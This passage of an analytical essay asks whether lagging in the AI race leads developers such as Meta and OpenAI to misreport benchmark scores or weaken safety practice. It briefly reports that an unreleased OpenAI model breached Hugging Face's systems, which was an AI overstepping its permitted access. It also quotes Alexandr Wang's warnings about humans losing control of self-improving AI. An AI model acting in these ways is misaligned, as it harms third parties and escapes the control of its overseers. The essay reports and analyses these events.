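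Experts disagreed about OpenAI's 2025 changes. Fortune reported that several praised the company for releasing the update voluntarily, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion from the framework "entirely unpersuasive."

OpenAI's decision to tighten its precautions in August 2026 had little to do with its rank either. OpenAI was a leading developer, and it acted because one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because it had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring would use computing power equal to about 20% of the work being monitored.

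Even then the direction was disputed, and outsiders apparently had reasons to suspect OpenAI of both weakening and strengthening its safeguards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, while OpenAI said the team remained. A day after that report appeared, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the company strengthening its rules.

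### Ordinary competition?

Some observers think Meta's recovery can be explained without a theory about corner-cutting. Bill Nguyen, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, told Forlini that Meta had caught up "way faster than I thought" and might win the race for consumer AI. He credited its huge investment in data centers. On this reading, Meta fell behind, spent heavily and built a better product, as companies in other industries do.

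The research on LMArena supports a more pessimistic version of the same view. Google, which was first on the leaderboard in April 2025, had also tested private variants, and Singh and colleagues blamed rules that rewarded any developer able to do this. If they are right, Meta's private testing was ordinary competition under bad rules. But Meta went beyond ordinary competition when it advertised the score of a model it hadn't released, which the rules didn't require.

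Forlini worries more about Meta's success than its earlier failure. Some safety experts want the leading developers to agree to slow down together, and Zuckerberg refuses. She compares the problem to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, because if Meta kept going, the others would have to speed up again or let it pass them. This fits the public version of the race model fairly well. Meta would be putting pressure on the leaders because it had caught up, whether or not it reported its scores honestly.

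Her argument probably gives Meta too much importance. Any capable developer, including the Chinese ones, could break such an agreement, and Meta only became a serious obstacle to it in late 2026. But a company near the front can do more to undermine a slowdown than one whose competitors aren't trying to stay ahead of it.

### Wang's warning

On November 22, 2026, Alexandr Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving." An Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, had just announced a proof, made with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Wang as predicting that models will be intelligent enough "to automate all of AI research." Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control if AI improved itself without constraints.

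He added that he found it equally hard to imagine people controlling an AI "1000x smarter" than they are in every field, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). He criticized colleagues in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable and called for actions "meaningfully" different from the default path. Jon Favreau, once President Obama's chief speechwriter, and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly responded with alarm.

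Wang was in an unusual position to give such a warning because Meta's framework makes him responsible for approving its most advanced models. After the backlash, he offered two examples of what leadership could do. Meta had delayed Muse for months, and Zuckerberg had called for most computing power to go to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself. Both came before the warning, so neither resulted from it. Putting customers first would also be easier for Meta than for a pure research lab, since Meta has billions of users.

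It is not yet clear whether Meta will change its practice, because Wang wrote the post less than two weeks before December 5. The framework offers a way to judge this. One of its threat scenarios is AI development that speeds up until a company can no longer test new abilities as fast as they appear. Meta counts progress as substantially faster than before if models keep mastering new benchmarks in several fields within six months of the benchmarks' publication. Meta must also revise the framework early if events have made it less adequate.

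Wang has come close to saying that they have. He could act on his warning by bringing forward the revision due in April 2027, setting firm limits on automated AI research inside Meta, or giving someone outside his chain of command the power to stop a release. If he did so while Meta was among the leading developers, it could be because successful developers become more careful or, more simply, because Alpöge's proof frightened him.

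### What can one company show about cause?

Nobody can observe what Meta would have done in April 2025 if Llama 4 had been the best model in the world, so the case can't show whether lagging caused the Maverick episode. Meta might have advertised a chat-tuned variant anyway, to look even further ahead. Better conduct in 2026 wouldn't settle the question, because Meta also changed its managers, finances, safety policy and approach to open weights while it was catching up, and several explanations would predict the same improvement.

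A single case can still shift the odds somewhat. Suppose that, if falling behind does encourage dishonesty, a lagging developer misleads people about 20% of its launches, and that otherwise the figure is 10%. One misleading launch by a lagging developer would then be twice as likely if the claim is true:

$$\frac{0.20}{0.10} = 2$$

Someone who gave the claim even odds should now consider it twice as likely to be true as false. The percentages behind this estimate are invented. People study Meta's launch because there was a scandal, so even this modest increase is too large. A fair count would include all the lagging developers that reported their scores properly and attracted no attention, as well as any leaders that misled people without being caught.

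A single company's case is more useful for disproving general claims than for proving them. Meta expanded its safety rules and published far more about its risks while it was behind, so falling behind does not always make a developer's safety work worse. The Llama 4 controversy also shows that a rich company with an established business can still have reason to exaggerate.

To get better evidence about cause, researchers could follow a dozen developers for several years, fix the measures of rank, honesty and safety in advance, and check whether conduct gets worse after a company falls behind. Somebody could also find out what happened inside Meta in the weeks before April 5, 2025. Messages in which managers approved the experimental variant's score because DeepSeek had embarrassed them would be better evidence about the cause than any comparison of dates. If the messages showed instead that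 a marketing employee had copied the highest number from a spreadsheet, the race would have been a much smaller factor.
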